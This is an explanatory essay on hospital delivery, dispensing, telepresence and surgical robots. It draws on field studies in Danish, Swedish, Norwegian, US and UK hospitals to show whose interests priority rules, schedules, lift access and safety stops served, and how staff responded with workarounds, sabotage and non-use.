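# Whose goals hospital robots serve when patients, nurses and managers disagree

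## Hospital robots and the people they answer to

Hospitals use robots to move supplies between departments, pick medicines from pharmacy shelves, bring a distant doctor to the bedside and help surgeons operate. The people around these robots want different things from them. Suppose a delivery robot brings medicines to a ward while the nurse who should unload it is changing a patient's dressing. Another patient is waiting for one of the medicines, pharmacy staff want the robot back for its next run, and a manager tracks the number of deliveries each month. If the nurse stops to unload the robot, the medicine arrives and the delivery count goes up, but the patient with the half-changed dressing has to wait. If the nurse finishes the dressing first, the medicine and the robot's next run are both delayed. No one here has done anything wrong, but whoever decided that the robot would come at that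 hour and that a nurse would unload it favoured some of these people over others.

A *party* is a group with a stake in what the robot does: patients, nurses, doctors, support staff, managers or the vendor. A *principal* is a party whose instructions or interests the robot's designers and owners intend it to act on. Hospital robots usually have several principals and also depend on people nobody thought of as principals.

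### Four kinds of robot

A delivery robot is a mobile robot that carries goods such as medication, linen, meals, specimens or waste through a hospital. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) names HelpMate as the first one built to take pharmacy supplies and patient records between departments and nursing stations. Delivery robots follow a route, avoid people and ride lifts largely on their own. The Texas company Diligent Robotics claims that Moxi, its delivery robot with an arm, completes tasks "end-to-end even without Wi-Fi", according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Most delivery robots still need someone to put the specimen in the drawer and someone to take it out. They also share the lifts with everyone else in the hospital. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that they need chargers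 and cleaning stations as well as lifts.

A dispensing robot stays in the pharmacy. It is typically a closed cabinet in which a picking head moves along the shelves, takes the ordered pack and drops it onto a belt or chute. This picking needs no moment-to-moment supervision, but a prescriber and a pharmacist have already decided what to dispense. Staff must also stock the robot, handle packs that do not fit and clear jams.

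A telepresence robot lets a person elsewhere see, speak and sometimes act on the ward. It is usually a screen, camera and microphone on a wheeled base that the remote person steers, although some models can drive themselves to a bed. *Healthcare Robotics* (Riek, 2017) describes two uses: clinicians treating highly infectious patients from a safe distance, and an adult child keeping in touch with an older parent. Because the robot decides little for itself, whom it serves depends mostly on who may log in and whether the person being called can refuse.

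Surgical robots are generally the least independent hospital robots. With the da Vinci system, the surgeon works joysticks at a console away from the operating table, and robotic arms above the patient reproduce the movements. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 42 of them (86%) at level 1 of 5, where the surgeon is in continuous control, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots include one that mills bone for a joint implant. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) uses a six-level scale and puts bone milling at level 4. Because the scales differ, the level number matters less than the division of work, in which the surgeon approves a plan, watches the machine cut and can stop it. Experimental systems have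 gone further and joined pieces of intestine under supervision, but *The robotic PIANO* stresses that they did so in controlled conditions.

### The parties and what they want

Riek sorts the people around a healthcare robot into three tiers. Patients, clinicians and unpaid carers are primary because they are likely to use robots regularly. Administrators, manufacturers and cleaning staff are secondary, and policy makers, insurers and advocacy groups are tertiary. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) object to such tiers because they centre on the user and obscure the people who keep the robot running. They point to an alternative that separates people by whether they provide a service, receive it, maintain the robot or happen to be nearby. The second scheme is better for studying conflicts. Riek's scheme puts a cleaner who wipes down a robot after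 every infectious load in the second tier, though that cleaner may spend more time on the machine than any doctor.

Patients typically want the right medicine or the right doctor in time, and they want privacy; some would rather have a human being for anything intimate or serious. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* summarises research that found nurses open to robots that lighten their workload, smooth their workflow and make up for short staffing. Nurses also tend to want to choose when they are interrupted. Doctors usually want to see patients from another building, or to work inside a body with a steadier instrument and a better view. Support staff (porters, cleaners, pharmacy assistants) have conflicting interests, since the robot may spare them heavy or tedious trips that the hospital pays them to make.

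Managers want higher throughput, lower costs, nurses who stay in the job and a purchase they can defend to a board. Vendors want contracts and renewals, and some also want data. Diligent Robotics uses what its robots record in hospitals to train the software for the whole fleet, so a trip down a crowded corridor has some value to the company beyond the fee.

Conflicts can also arise within one group. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a care home scenario in which a robot is refilling water for all the residents on one caregiver's orders when another caregiver of equal standing gives it an urgent order. A curious resident then asks about someone who has fallen, and the robot must not tell. The person who fell is not in the room but has the most to lose if the robot answers wrongly.

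The word "user" covers four positions that are useful to separate. In the medicine drawer example, the hospital's management is the buyer, the pharmacist who sends the robot out gives the command, the nurse at the destination does the support work, and the patient is the person affected. One person can hold several positions. A surgeon at a console, for example, gives the commands and may also have pressed for the purchase. The positions come with very different powers, since the buyer can cancel the contract while the patient may not know that a robot was involved.

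### Support work

Support work is what people must do so that the robot can do its job: loading, receiving, cleaning, clearing its path and rescuing it. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, set out the steps for a delivery robot. Without the robot, one porter walks to the item, picks it up, carries it across the building and hands it over. With the robot, a worker walks to it, loads it and spends some minutes sending it off. Then a worker, often a different one, has to go to the destination and empty it, and after a specimen run someone cleans it. The robot saves the carrying but adds a second walk, some coordination and some waiting. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the length of the corridor and what the second worker was doing at the time.

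Researchers who study automation elsewhere have found the same pattern and call the extra labour "patchwork". *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) lists three kinds: doing the machine's job when it fails, watching it for signs of failure, and adjusting the surroundings so that it can operate. The people who do this work are often those whose tasks the machine was supposed to take over. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) concludes from this literature that robots redistribute human work more than they replace it.

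Some employers make support work a job, called "robot wrangler". Porfirio and colleagues reviewed 36 research papers that use the term and found that the duties include maintenance, protection, remote control, explanation and tidying up. Most of the papers describe people appointed to the role, and only two describe people who fell into it. The reviewers suspect that this reflects what researchers write down. A nurse who frees a stuck robot on the way to a patient is also doing support work, but it isn't in the nurse's job description.

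### How a robot comes to serve a goal

A robot need not want anything in order to serve one party's goal better than another's. There are at least four ways in which this happens, and the most literal is the programmed objective. Siwek and Świetlicka built a simulated dispatcher that decides, for each new request, whether a robot or a person should carry it. It forecasts what would follow from each choice *a* and picks the one with the lowest score:

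$$L(a) = \sum_j w_j \, [\hat{C}_j(a) - d_j]_+$$

Here $\hat{C}_j(a)$ is the time at which request *j* would be complete, $d_j$ is its deadline and $w_j$ is its weight. The bracket with the plus sign counts minutes late and ignores minutes early. Laboratory specimens have a weight of 4 and everything else has a weight of 1. A specimen that comes 5 minutes late adds 20 to the score and a supply order that comes 15 minutes late adds 15, so if the robot has to make one of them late, it will be the supply order. The formula has no term for interrupting a nurse, so the minutes a worker gives to the robot count only if they make some request late. Designers could leave this term out without being hostile to nurses.

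Access rights matter as much but get less attention. Someone decides whose badge opens the robot's drawer, who can summon it or cancel a run, which doors and lifts respond to it, and who can watch through its camera. If only the pharmacy can send the robot out, it effectively works for the pharmacy, even if it visits many wards.

Whom a robot suits also depends on where and when it works. The same machine helps on a night shift with long walks and few staff, but gets in the way during the morning medicine round. Porfirio and colleagues imagine a hospital in which a robot fails to understand the spoken instructions of a nurse whose hands are full. An engineer starts on a repair that will take weeks to test. The administrators don't want to wait, so they move the medicine deliveries to quieter hours, which gives a new grievance to the nurses, who had got used to the old timetable. The administrators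 have changed whom the robot suits without changing its software.

Measurement has a slower influence, because it shapes what managers reward and what vendors improve. Diligent Robotics publishes totals of deliveries, steps saved, hours saved and lift rides. A stricter measure, released staff time, subtracts the support work a robot requires from the staff time it saves. A robot can score well on deliveries and badly on released staff time, and a manager who sees only the delivery total has no reason to suspect the problem. Even released staff time describes the robot system and not what people experience, as Siwek and Świetlicka say of their own version. It counts ten minutes of help in a quiet hour the same as ten minutes during an emergency.

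### Forms of settlement

A settlement is the arrangement, formal or not, under which work went on after a conflict over the robot. It does not imply that anyone agreed to it. These are the main forms:

- Priority rule: the programmed order in which a robot serves competing requests.
- Changed schedule: someone moves the robot's runs, or the ward's own routines, to hours when they collide less.
- Added staff: the hospital hires or assigns people to do the support work.
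- Workaround: an unofficial way of getting the work done that avoids the robot or its rules.
- Sabotage: someone deliberately damages, blocks or disables the robot.
- Non-use: people who are free to use the robot or not stop calling on it.
- Bargaining: the parties negotiate the terms of the robot's use, often through a union.
- Withdrawal: the hospital or the vendor takes the robot out of service.

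Patients, nurses and managers have different options when they disagree about what a robot should do. Changing a priority rule requires access to the software, and adding staff requires a budget, so usually only managers and vendors can do either. A porter or a nurse on a night shift can use a workaround without asking anyone. Patients can do little beyond refusing the robot in person.

### What each kind of evidence can show

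The evidence is more limited than the number of publications suggests. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature up to January 2022, excluding surgery, and found only 16% of the systems in practical use. The rest were in testing or development, where conflicts over daily work have had little time to appear.

Press reports and company announcements are often the first sign that a robot is in use, and they can cover a dispute while it is still going on, but their figures tend to come from people with an interest in the robots' success. In July 2026 Moscow's deputy mayor Anastasia Rakova announced that six delivery robots in two hospitals had made over 4,500 deliveries in three months, covered some 2,000 kilometres and saved nearly 3,000 hours of staff time, as reported in Агентство «Москва»'s *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах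 пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). That is about 39 minutes saved per delivery, over an average distance of roughly 450 metres. At the walking speed that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, 72 metres a minute, a person would cover that distance and walk back in under 13 minutes. Queues for lifts and waits at counters may account for some of the difference, but the totals don't show whether they do, or whether anyone subtracted the time staff spent supporting the robots.

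Interviews can show what people fear, resent and would put up with, which logs don't record. They are weakest when the people interviewed have never worked with the machine. For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses in Singapore, all aged 32 or under, who knew robots only from pilots, demonstrations and hearsay. Such interviews are good evidence of what nurses expect, but they cannot show who ends up unloading the robot.

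A trial compares work with and without the robot, so it can support a claim that the robot caused a gain or a loss. It covers only what its designers chose to measure, and if nobody measured the burden on one party, that party will seem to have borne none. Trials also tend to be short. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few hospital systems have had long field tests, and includes a 125-day pilot of medicine delivery on two units among those few. When a trial ends, the robot may still be a novelty and people may still feel goodwill toward it.

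In a simulation, researchers can change one rule while holding everything else constant, which they could not do on a working ward. Siwek and Świetlicka replayed 33,079 transport requests from a German university hospital under many different dispatch rules. Their simulation relies on many assumptions. The hospital's records did not state what each request was for, so the researchers assigned the task types themselves, and the simulated workers never complain or find workarounds.

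The best source on how a conflict unfolded is ethnography, in which a researcher observes people at work over a long period and usually interviews them too. Sergeeva (2025), in *Robots in our Midst*, describes the method as giving up any fixed idea of what the technology is or ought to do and following what people do around it. An observer who stays for months can see unreported support work and workarounds that staff would not admit to a manager. But an ethnography covers only one hospital or a handful, on the shifts when the researcher was there. It cannot show how common a conflict is, and it rarely includes a ward without the robot for comparison. Some of the most detailed ethnographies are also old, and the robots in them were clumsier than those on sale today.

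## Ethnographies of delivery robots on wards and in basements

Only four of the 47 publications in Ohneberg and colleagues' review were qualitative studies, and another five mixed qualitative and other methods. Delivery robots suit qualitative research because an observer in the corridor can see whether the robot or the person gives way.

### The same robot on two kinds of ward

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnographic data from a single hospital to compare how different units responded to the same delivery robot, Aethon's TUG, which announced its arrivals out loud. Post-partum units worked the robot into their routines, while medical units, which had sicker patients, resisted it.

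Mutlu and Forlizzi traced the difference to the patients. Units with sicker patients had a different pace of work and fuller corridors. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for them. The robot also kept breaking down in the traffic and clutter.

*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) summarises the study and describes a cancer ward where staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed hours, and if nobody was there to put linen in its tray, the linen didn't move. On the postnatal ward, a support worker who had no patients to transport was always around to load it. Some of the goodwill on that ward may have come from having someone with time for the support work.

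A *New Scientist* report on the study, reposted by Bakadesuyo as *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes a postnatal worker who called the robot "my buddy" and a member of the cancer ward's nursing staff who remembered shouting at it, "Would you shut the hell up? Can't you see I'm on the phone?" Some staff kicked it. In Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi similarly said that the robot was kicked and cursed at on the cancer ward but decorated and serenaded on the maternity ward.

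Mutlu concluded that a robot with human-like abilities such as speech needs matching social behaviour. That is sensible advice for a designer, but it solves only part of the problem. Even if a TUG kept quiet during phone calls, someone would still have to load the linen, and on the cancer ward that person might be pushing a patient to the operating room.

The staff of the medical units disagreed with whoever had decided on the robot's hours and loading arrangements. The published accounts describe no settlement. The staff put up with the interruptions and extra handling, and occasionally kicked the robot. Any remedy had to come from the manufacturer, Aethon. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010) reported that the company was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

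### A Swedish trial in which nurses changed their minds

Opinions of a robot can also change within a single ward. In *Hospital robot at work*, Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues (2012) studied a robot in a small Swedish hospital and proposed four ways staff might see it: as something alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner. The same person could move from one view to another, for instance after working more closely with the robot.

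RobCab, a squat, lime-green robot, carried blood samples on an orthopaedic ward in 2011. The researchers introduced it to the nurses during a coffee break and had it deliver a box of chocolates. According to Scienceline, the chocolates didn't help much, and the nurses expected the robot to get in the way. They came to accept it as it kept delivering samples, and one nicknamed it Kermit. Scienceline also reports that the nurses had more time for individual care, but gives no measurement. A later seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, which Siwek and Świetlicka cite, found that a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on nurses' walking distances or stress.

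RobCab carried samples for the nurses, but everyone who walked along the corridor had to make room for it, including patients recovering from operations. The robot was slow to react when someone stood in its path, so people weren't sure whether it would move aside. Ljungblad pointed out that patients coming out of surgery don't want a robot to run them over. The uncertainty caused some traffic jams, and eventually people got into the habit of keeping well clear of the robot.

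RobCab is weak evidence that staff just need time to get used to a robot, because it was on the ward for a research trial and the nurses had signed consent forms to take part. At a Danish hospital, some staff were still hostile to the robots four years after they arrived.

### Kitchen staff and porters in a Danish basement

In 2016 a medium-sized hospital in Sønderborg, in southern Denmark, installed two mobile robots to pull carts through its basement. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports on fieldwork there in May 2020. The fieldwork included interviews with 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, observation of the robots, and guided tours on which kitchen staff explained their tasks. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023),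 returns to this material, says more about the porters and adds two other hospitals.

The managers had introduced a new food service to give patients better meals, and they wanted to spare the kitchen staff the heavy carts of cutlery, glasses and dishes that came with it. A kitchen worker uses a tablet to send a robot, which identifies the right cart by its QR code, hooks on to it and pulls it to a set spot in the basement. A kitchen worker then pushes the cart into a lift and takes it up to the ward, because the robot doesn't fit in the lift with a cart attached. Management considered the robots too unreliable for critical loads such as blood.

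The porters shared the corridors with the robots and gained nothing from them. They drove large, fast trucks, while the robots moved slowly, often down the middle of passages too narrow to overtake in. One porter called them "two pains in my ass". A kitchen worker suggested that the porters' deeper grievance was a threat to their trade, because the job of moving food trolleys had passed from porters to the kitchen and then to robots. The kitchen worker was guessing at the porters' motives, and the porters whom Tornbjerg Eriksen quotes complain about space and speed, but both explanations may be true.

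Some porters sabotaged the robots. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup report that it was not uncommon for frustrated workers to switch the robots off, lock them in rooms or pour food into them. Porters also left objects where the robots were meant to drop their carts, which could keep the robots from finishing their jobs for the whole day.

To ease tensions, the hospital and the robots' developers marked robot lanes at the corridor junctions, but the robots kept leaving the lanes to avoid people and objects. The kitchen staff voted to name the robots Prop and Berta, after a man and his cow in a Danish children's story, and the kitchen manager hoped the names would make people gentler with the robots. When porters swore at the robots, the manager asked them to speak nicely to Berta. Some of the kitchen staff liked the names, but some porters thought the whole thing was rubbish. Neither the paper nor the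 thesis describes anyone bargaining with the porters over when the robots ran or which corridors they used.

In practice, eight of the 16 kitchen staff did the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they couldn't rely on the machines. One worker said the robots would have been needed that evening, but the staff left them on their chargers because they could fetch the carts faster themselves.

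The kitchen staff therefore bore much of the burden of a system that was supposed to help them. They were pushing carts again, and they also had to search the corridors for missing robots, steer faulty ones back by joystick and phone the supplier. If the supplier didn't answer, the robots stood idle until the next day. One of the younger workers said that mostly older staff on the morning shift used the robots, because the carts were heavy. Those older workers were probably the worst affected when a robot failed to turn up. The robots also delayed porters and anyone else stuck behind them.

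### How the safety stops fed the conflict

The robots stopped whenever a person or an object came too close. This protected patients, visitors and staff on foot, but in a narrow basement it also set off a chain of events that made the conflict worse. Put together from the paper and the thesis, it went roughly like this:

1. A porter on a truck comes up behind a robot or meets it head-on, and there isn't room to pass.
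2. The robot's sensors register someone too close. It halts, flashes its lights and repeats "Please step back".
3. It may stay there for about five minutes while it works out its position again. With a cart attached, it can block the whole corridor.
4. A porter who has lost several minutes to somebody else's dishes switches a robot off or puts something in its way.
5. The obstructed robot stops again, often in the middle of the corridor, and holds up more people. They can include the porters themselves.
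6. The cart doesn't arrive. The kitchen staff can see on the tablet roughly where the robot is, as long as it is in range, but they can't see what has gone wrong. The cause could be a technical fault, a forgotten box or a porter.
7. After enough of these episodes, the kitchen staff stop relying on the robots and fetch the carts themselves.

On one trip that Tornbjerg Eriksen followed, a porter drove too close to a robot and it stopped. It set off again, but a healthcare worker stepped out in front of it. While it stood telling people to step back, a kitchen worker arrived with a cart of hot meals for patients and couldn't get past. After five minutes the robot moved on, hooked up its cart and blocked the corridor again with a wide turn. Another porter then had to follow it in a truck at the robot's speed. The deputy kitchen manager had described this kind of job as seven steps, but Tornbjerg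 Eriksen counted 28. Only two of the 16 kitchen staff knew about several of the extra steps.

Tornbjerg and Kanstrup attribute much of the anger to people not realising that the robots stopped to avoid hurting anyone. Knowing this seems to have helped the kitchen staff, who usually gave a halted robot time to recover, but it would not have saved the porters the five minutes they lost. A smaller safety distance might have saved that time, but it would have put patients and visitors walking through the basement at more risk. Setting the sensor therefore also meant choosing between the porters' time and other people's safety, even if nobody at the hospital thought of it that way.

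### Who was responsible for the robots

No single person at Sønderborg was responsible for dealing with the robots' faults, which Tornbjerg Eriksen believes did a lot of damage. Her thesis also covers two other Danish hospitals with different arrangements: Aabenraa, which belongs to the same organisation as Sønderborg and shares its management team, and Odense University Hospital, which is separate.

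| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Main load | Carts of cutlery and dishes | Kitchen carts | Blood samples |
| Where they ran | Narrow, crowded basement | Basement, kitchen, lifts and wards | Wide corridors on the ground and first floors |
| Who dealt with faults | Kitchen staff and the supplier | A technician who had other duties | A technical manager who had built the robots |
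| Interviews | 26 | 15 | 20 with laboratory staff, one with the technical manager |

Odense was by far the most harmonious of the three. The technical manager had built the robots from mobile bases and spare parts, trained the staff and monitored the machines from a phone, sometimes while in Italy. As a rule, work on any fault had to begin within five minutes, because the manager feared annoyed staff would give up on the robots. The laboratory staff knew whom to call. Unlike nurses on the TUG's cancer ward, they could also finish what they were doing before unloading a waiting robot. They liked the older robot enough to decorate it for Christmas, although the hygiene nurses objected and the technical manager kept taking the decorations off.

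The manager's conscientiousness is only part of the explanation. The Odense robots carried small loads along wide corridors. The manager had tested robots in the basement and decided that they would never work among the trucks, beds and bicycles. The same manager was responsible for the robots, had the power to decide where they could go, and knew how to reprogram them. Nobody in Sønderborg seems to have had that combination. Because the two cases differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

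At the hospital in Aabenraa, staff could call a technician, but the kitchen staff still lost confidence in the robots, which suggests that naming a responsible person is not enough. Many of the calls were about robots standing still as programmed. To avoid congestion, the software let only one robot at a time into certain zones, such as the kitchen, and the others waited outside. The technician knew that most of these stoppages cleared up within ten minutes, but the kitchen staff didn't, and they thought the robots blocking the corridor were broken. When asked how anyone could trust the robots, the technician said that all one could do was set them up, "take a chance.. And hope it works."

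The delays in Aabenraa also moved work from one shift to another. If robots loaded with dirty dishes stood still during the day, the dishes reached the kitchen late. One worker said a whole day's washing-up could fall to the one person on the evening shift, who couldn't finish it. Some kitchen staff got around this by moving the carts themselves. The evidence from Aabenraa is thinner than from the other two hospitals because building work and the summer holidays had taken most of the robots out of service during the fieldwork.

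Even in Odense the arrangement worked best for the people who used the robots. The laboratory staff had a name and a phone number for reporting faults. A mail worker, however, several times found a delivery scooter knocked over and letters all over the floor, because the smaller robot couldn't detect objects below a certain height. The mail worker complained to the children's hospital, where the robot started its runs, but nothing changed. When the researcher, Tornbjerg Eriksen, mentioned the problem to the technical manager, he immediately reprogrammed the robot to keep away from the walls at those spots.

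The porters are also largely missing from the Odense findings. Laboratory staff could still order a porter to carry samples, but the robots now carried most of them. The interviews were with the laboratory staff, who gained from the robots, and the manager who ran the robots. They were unlikely to reveal whether the porters resented losing the sample runs or were glad to be rid of them.

### Who waits for the lift

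The conflict is easier to see at the lifts, because a robot and a hospital bed can't use the same one at once. In Aabenraa a robot waited outside until the lift was empty and then took control of it, and everyone else had to wait until it had finished. To get the lifts back, the porters often pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons, which were meant for safety. This let the porters finish their work sooner, but it delayed the delivery of dishes to the kitchen.

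The robots in Odense gave way to people more. A robot took the lift only after no one had used it for 15 seconds, so at busy times the robot and the blood samples it carried often had to wait. People could ride with the robot, but it parked in the middle of the lift. One laboratory worker said this left enough room for a person, but not for a person with a trolley.

St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, gave its robots the most priority. In 2006 it brought in 21 robots to carry rubbish, food and equipment, and initially programmed them to override everyone else who wanted the lift. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels — with personality* describes a nurse who was moving a patient from recovery when a robot took over the lift. The nurse and the patient had to get out in the basement and wait until the robot had finished.

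In Trondheim, a nurse wanted to take a patient in the lift, while the hospital wanted its goods delivered. The priority rule already put deliveries first, so the nurse and the patient lost out. Roger Søraa, one of the researchers who studied the robots, thinks they should not be able to take over lifts when sick patients need them. He is surely right, but the new rule would make some deliveries late, and someone would have to decide how much delay to accept.

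The complaint about the lift is more convincing because the researchers hadn't set out to study robots. They were asking staff, patients and visitors how they moved around the hospital's new buildings, and the robots kept coming up. Some people liked the robots. Søraa and Fostervold (2021), in *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital*, argue that voices and appearance can make robots seem more alive and more acceptable. The robots in Trondheim spoke a strong local dialect. The father of a terminally ill child smiled at one that was stuck between some trolleys and kept ordering them to move. The cancer staff who worked with the TUG had jobs to get done, and they had found much the same pushiness insulting.

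### Thirty jobs at a San Francisco hospital

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used 27 TUG robots in its new hospital at Mission Bay. Gold (2016) reported in *R2D2's next assignment*, for Kaiser Health News, that the robots made more than 157,000 trips in about a year, carrying food, linen, medicines and waste. The article is a news report, not an ethnography, but it includes both a manager's account and a nurse's.

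Dan Henroid, the director of nutrition and food services, ran the robots and said that no one in the hospital had lost a job to them. UCSF was hiring for the new building at the time, and the robots had let Henroid hire about 30 fewer people. Mardi Thompson, a nurse in neonatal intensive care, said, "Definitely there are jobs lost."

Both can be right, because no employee was dismissed but about 30 jobs were never created. Henroid was counting existing employees, while Thompson was thinking of people the hospital might otherwise have hired. The robots had cost about $6 million, including changes to the building, or roughly $200,000 for each job avoided. Assuming each worker would have cost $60,000 a year, the hospital would recover that money in a little over three years, before any spending on maintenance. Henroid said the robots had saved the hospital money by making transport more efficient.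 A good part of that saving presumably came from not paying wages for the jobs Thompson was complaining about.

They also described the daily work differently. Henroid said the kitchen had taken to its robots and named them after fruit. Thompson found them helpful but "also kind of a pain", and had seen them run into computers, glass doors and each other. Sometimes two of them got stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass. Thompson said the robots had improved over the year.

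The hospital's management determined how the robots affected jobs when it decided how many people to hire. Blocked passages were a minor inconvenience for the nurses. The people who were never hired were harmed more, and they could not kick a robot or complain to a manager.

### Poor fit or conflicting interests

All these cases can be read as showing that the robots fit poorly with the work around them. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) similarly write that wider use of robots in patient care will depend partly on designs that align with clinical workflows. This reading is attractive because it suggests that better robots, timetables and buildings could solve the problems without anyone having to lose out.

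The TUG did well on one ward and badly on another in the same hospital. In Odense, the robots were useful because the corridors suited them and repairs were quick. In Sønderborg, the kitchen staff had good reason to want the robots to succeed, but half of them still did the robots' work by hand. The robots' unreliability explains this better than a conflict of interests between the kitchen staff and their managers does.

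The reading fits the porters less well. Tornbjerg Eriksen noticed that groups reacted differently to the same halted robot, and proposed a "benefit factor" by which staff who got no benefit from the robots were the most likely to be frustrated. Her own observations suggest a small correction. Patients in the basement gained nothing from the robots but tended to be curious about them, and some other staff were amused and happy to wait. The porters gained nothing and also lost time.

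This doesn't quite prove that interests were decisive. The porters drove fast trucks and probably lost more time to each stop than the kitchen staff did, so the robots may just have fitted their work badly. A better test would be to have the robots carry some of the porters' own loads in the same corridors. If the porters then put up with the stops, that would suggest the earlier trouble was about who benefited. None of these studies includes such a case.

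But whether a robot fits depends on whose work you consider. The lift rule at St. Olavs worked very well for delivering goods but badly for moving patients. A separate lift for the robots might have satisfied everyone, but the hospital would have had to pay for it. At UCSF, a better fit wouldn't have protected jobs, because the more reliably the robots worked, the fewer people the hospital needed to hire.

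Tornbjerg and Kanstrup suggest that a pilot might have revealed the problems in Sønderborg before the final installation. It probably would have shown that the corridors were too narrow and the stops too frequent. The hospital could then have moved the robots, as Odense did, or given them up, as a Tacoma health system did with the 14 Moxi robots described in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. If it had kept them in the basement, it would still have had to offer the porters something in return for the lost time.

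## A field study of dispensing robots in two hospital pharmacies

The porters in Sønderborg could switch a robot off, but a dispensing robot works inside a closed cabinet and responds only to people with the right codes, so conflicts over it are mostly about queues and passwords. In *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations*, Barrett, Oborn and colleagues (2012) followed such conflicts in two UK hospital pharmacies, to which they gave the pseudonyms Duke and Princess. Both belonged to the same health organisation. Each had the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff and dispensed 300 to 350 prescriptions a day.

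Seven or eight of the 12 staff were pharmacists and technicians, who made up medicines for named patients at the front of the pharmacy. Pharmacists had at least four years of university education, and technicians had at least two years of college. The other four or five were assistants, who needed no training to start. They stocked the pharmacy's shelves and sent supplies to wards and clinics. *Boundary Relations* (Barrett, Oborn and colleagues, 2007), an earlier working paper on the same pharmacies, describes the assistants' routine before the robots. They went to the wards first thing to list what each one needed for the week, collected the items from the pharmacy shelves, and had the orders boxed by one o'clock. They worked at their own pace and hardly needed to talk to each other.

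The researchers watched the work for 20 days, held 41 interviews and sat in on five project meetings. Interviews began in July 2004, a few months after Duke installed its robot, but observation began only in October 2005, when Princess installed one. We therefore know about Duke's first year and a half mainly from what people said about it. The assistants were uneasy about speaking on tape and talked more freely while they worked, so some of the best evidence about them is in the field notes. The machines are about 20 years old now, but *Replacing automated medication dispensing machines* reports that central dispensing robots have become commonplace in hospitals, and their picking arms still have to take requests in some order.

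### The machine and its access codes

Each robot was about the size of a small walk-in cupboard and held roughly 10,000 packs. To load it, an assistant scanned a pack's barcode and put it on a belt at the back, and the picking arm carried it to a space of the right size. The same arm sent ordered packs down chutes to the front. It could move only one pack at a time. An emergency chute at the back ejected packs that the robot couldn't identify or find room for.

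Pharmacists and technicians ordered from computers at the front, which showed whether the robot had an item and which chute it would come down. They had insisted on this feedback, which the vendor's original system didn't provide. Without it, staff would have known an item was missing only when it failed to appear. "We like our robot talking," one pharmacist explained. The assistants' terminal at the back still gave no feedback. Assistants couldn't change the robot's settings with their codes, and they had to fetch a technician to clear a jam.

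This division began during the planning. The chief pharmacist had argued to the hospital's administrators that a robot would reduce errors and raise productivity, as a 2001 report from the government's Audit Commission had also suggested. The pharmacists could have planned the rest alone, but they chose to work with the technicians. The two groups visited the vendor together and met regularly for several months. Pharmacists hoped to get out of the dispensary and spend more time on research and on the wards. Technicians wanted new skills and higher status. Nobody included the assistants in the planning. They were mildly enthusiastic about the robot but didn't expect it to do much for them.

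Duke also got a lower price from the vendor under an agreement that included a research programme. Pharmacy researchers compared dispensing errors and dispensary efficiency before and after the robot arrived. Both measures are sensible, but they concern the front of the pharmacy and wouldn't get worse if an assistant missed a break to keep the robot stocked.

### The priority rule

Because everyone shared the arm, somebody had to decide whose request it would take first. Pharmacists and technicians had a hand in programming the order, and the assistants did not:

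1. Dispensary orders, for patients who were waiting for their medicines.
2. Distribution orders, which the assistants placed for wards and clinics.
3. Loading, which the assistants also did.

The rule caused the most trouble around noon, when the hospital's clinics sent many patients to the pharmacy. Dispensary orders kept the arm busy, and loading stopped. The assistants used to put away a trolley of stock quickly, sometimes a whole wrapped bundle at a time. Now they fed in single packs when the robot could accept them, and the job took all day while trolleys filled the back of the pharmacy. One assistant nodded towards the front and explained that the people there came first, then distribution, then loading.

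The rule could also work against the people it favoured. A robot that loads last will run low on stock during a busy spell, and it can't supply a medicine that is still on a trolley at the back when a technician orders it. Items did run out more often. Staff at the front of the pharmacy therefore needed the loading done too, which may be why managers acted on the backlog fairly soon.

### How the pharmacies dealt with the loading backlog

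Managers first changed the timetable. At Princess, one assistant began work at seven in the morning, two hours earlier than before, so that she could load the robot before anyone else needed it. At Duke, new stock now reached the pharmacy first thing in the morning instead of in the afternoon. A pharmacy manager said the rescheduling was meant to affect the dispensary as little as possible. Neither paper mentions any compensation for the assistant's earlier start.

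The chief technician then listed items to keep partly in the robot and partly on ordinary shelves. This left less to load into the robot, but the assistants had to stock two places and remember what was where. One said that a single big job had become two smaller ones, with more to think about. Some days the assistants skipped breaks or stayed late to keep up.

A longer loading belt helped the assistants more. A senior pharmacist at Duke raised the problem with the vendor, which was working on something similar for another pharmacy, and Duke added the belt in January 2005. An assistant could now scan up to 60 packs on to it and then do other work, while the arm put the packs away whenever it was otherwise idle. Loading still came last, but the assistants no longer had to stand and wait.

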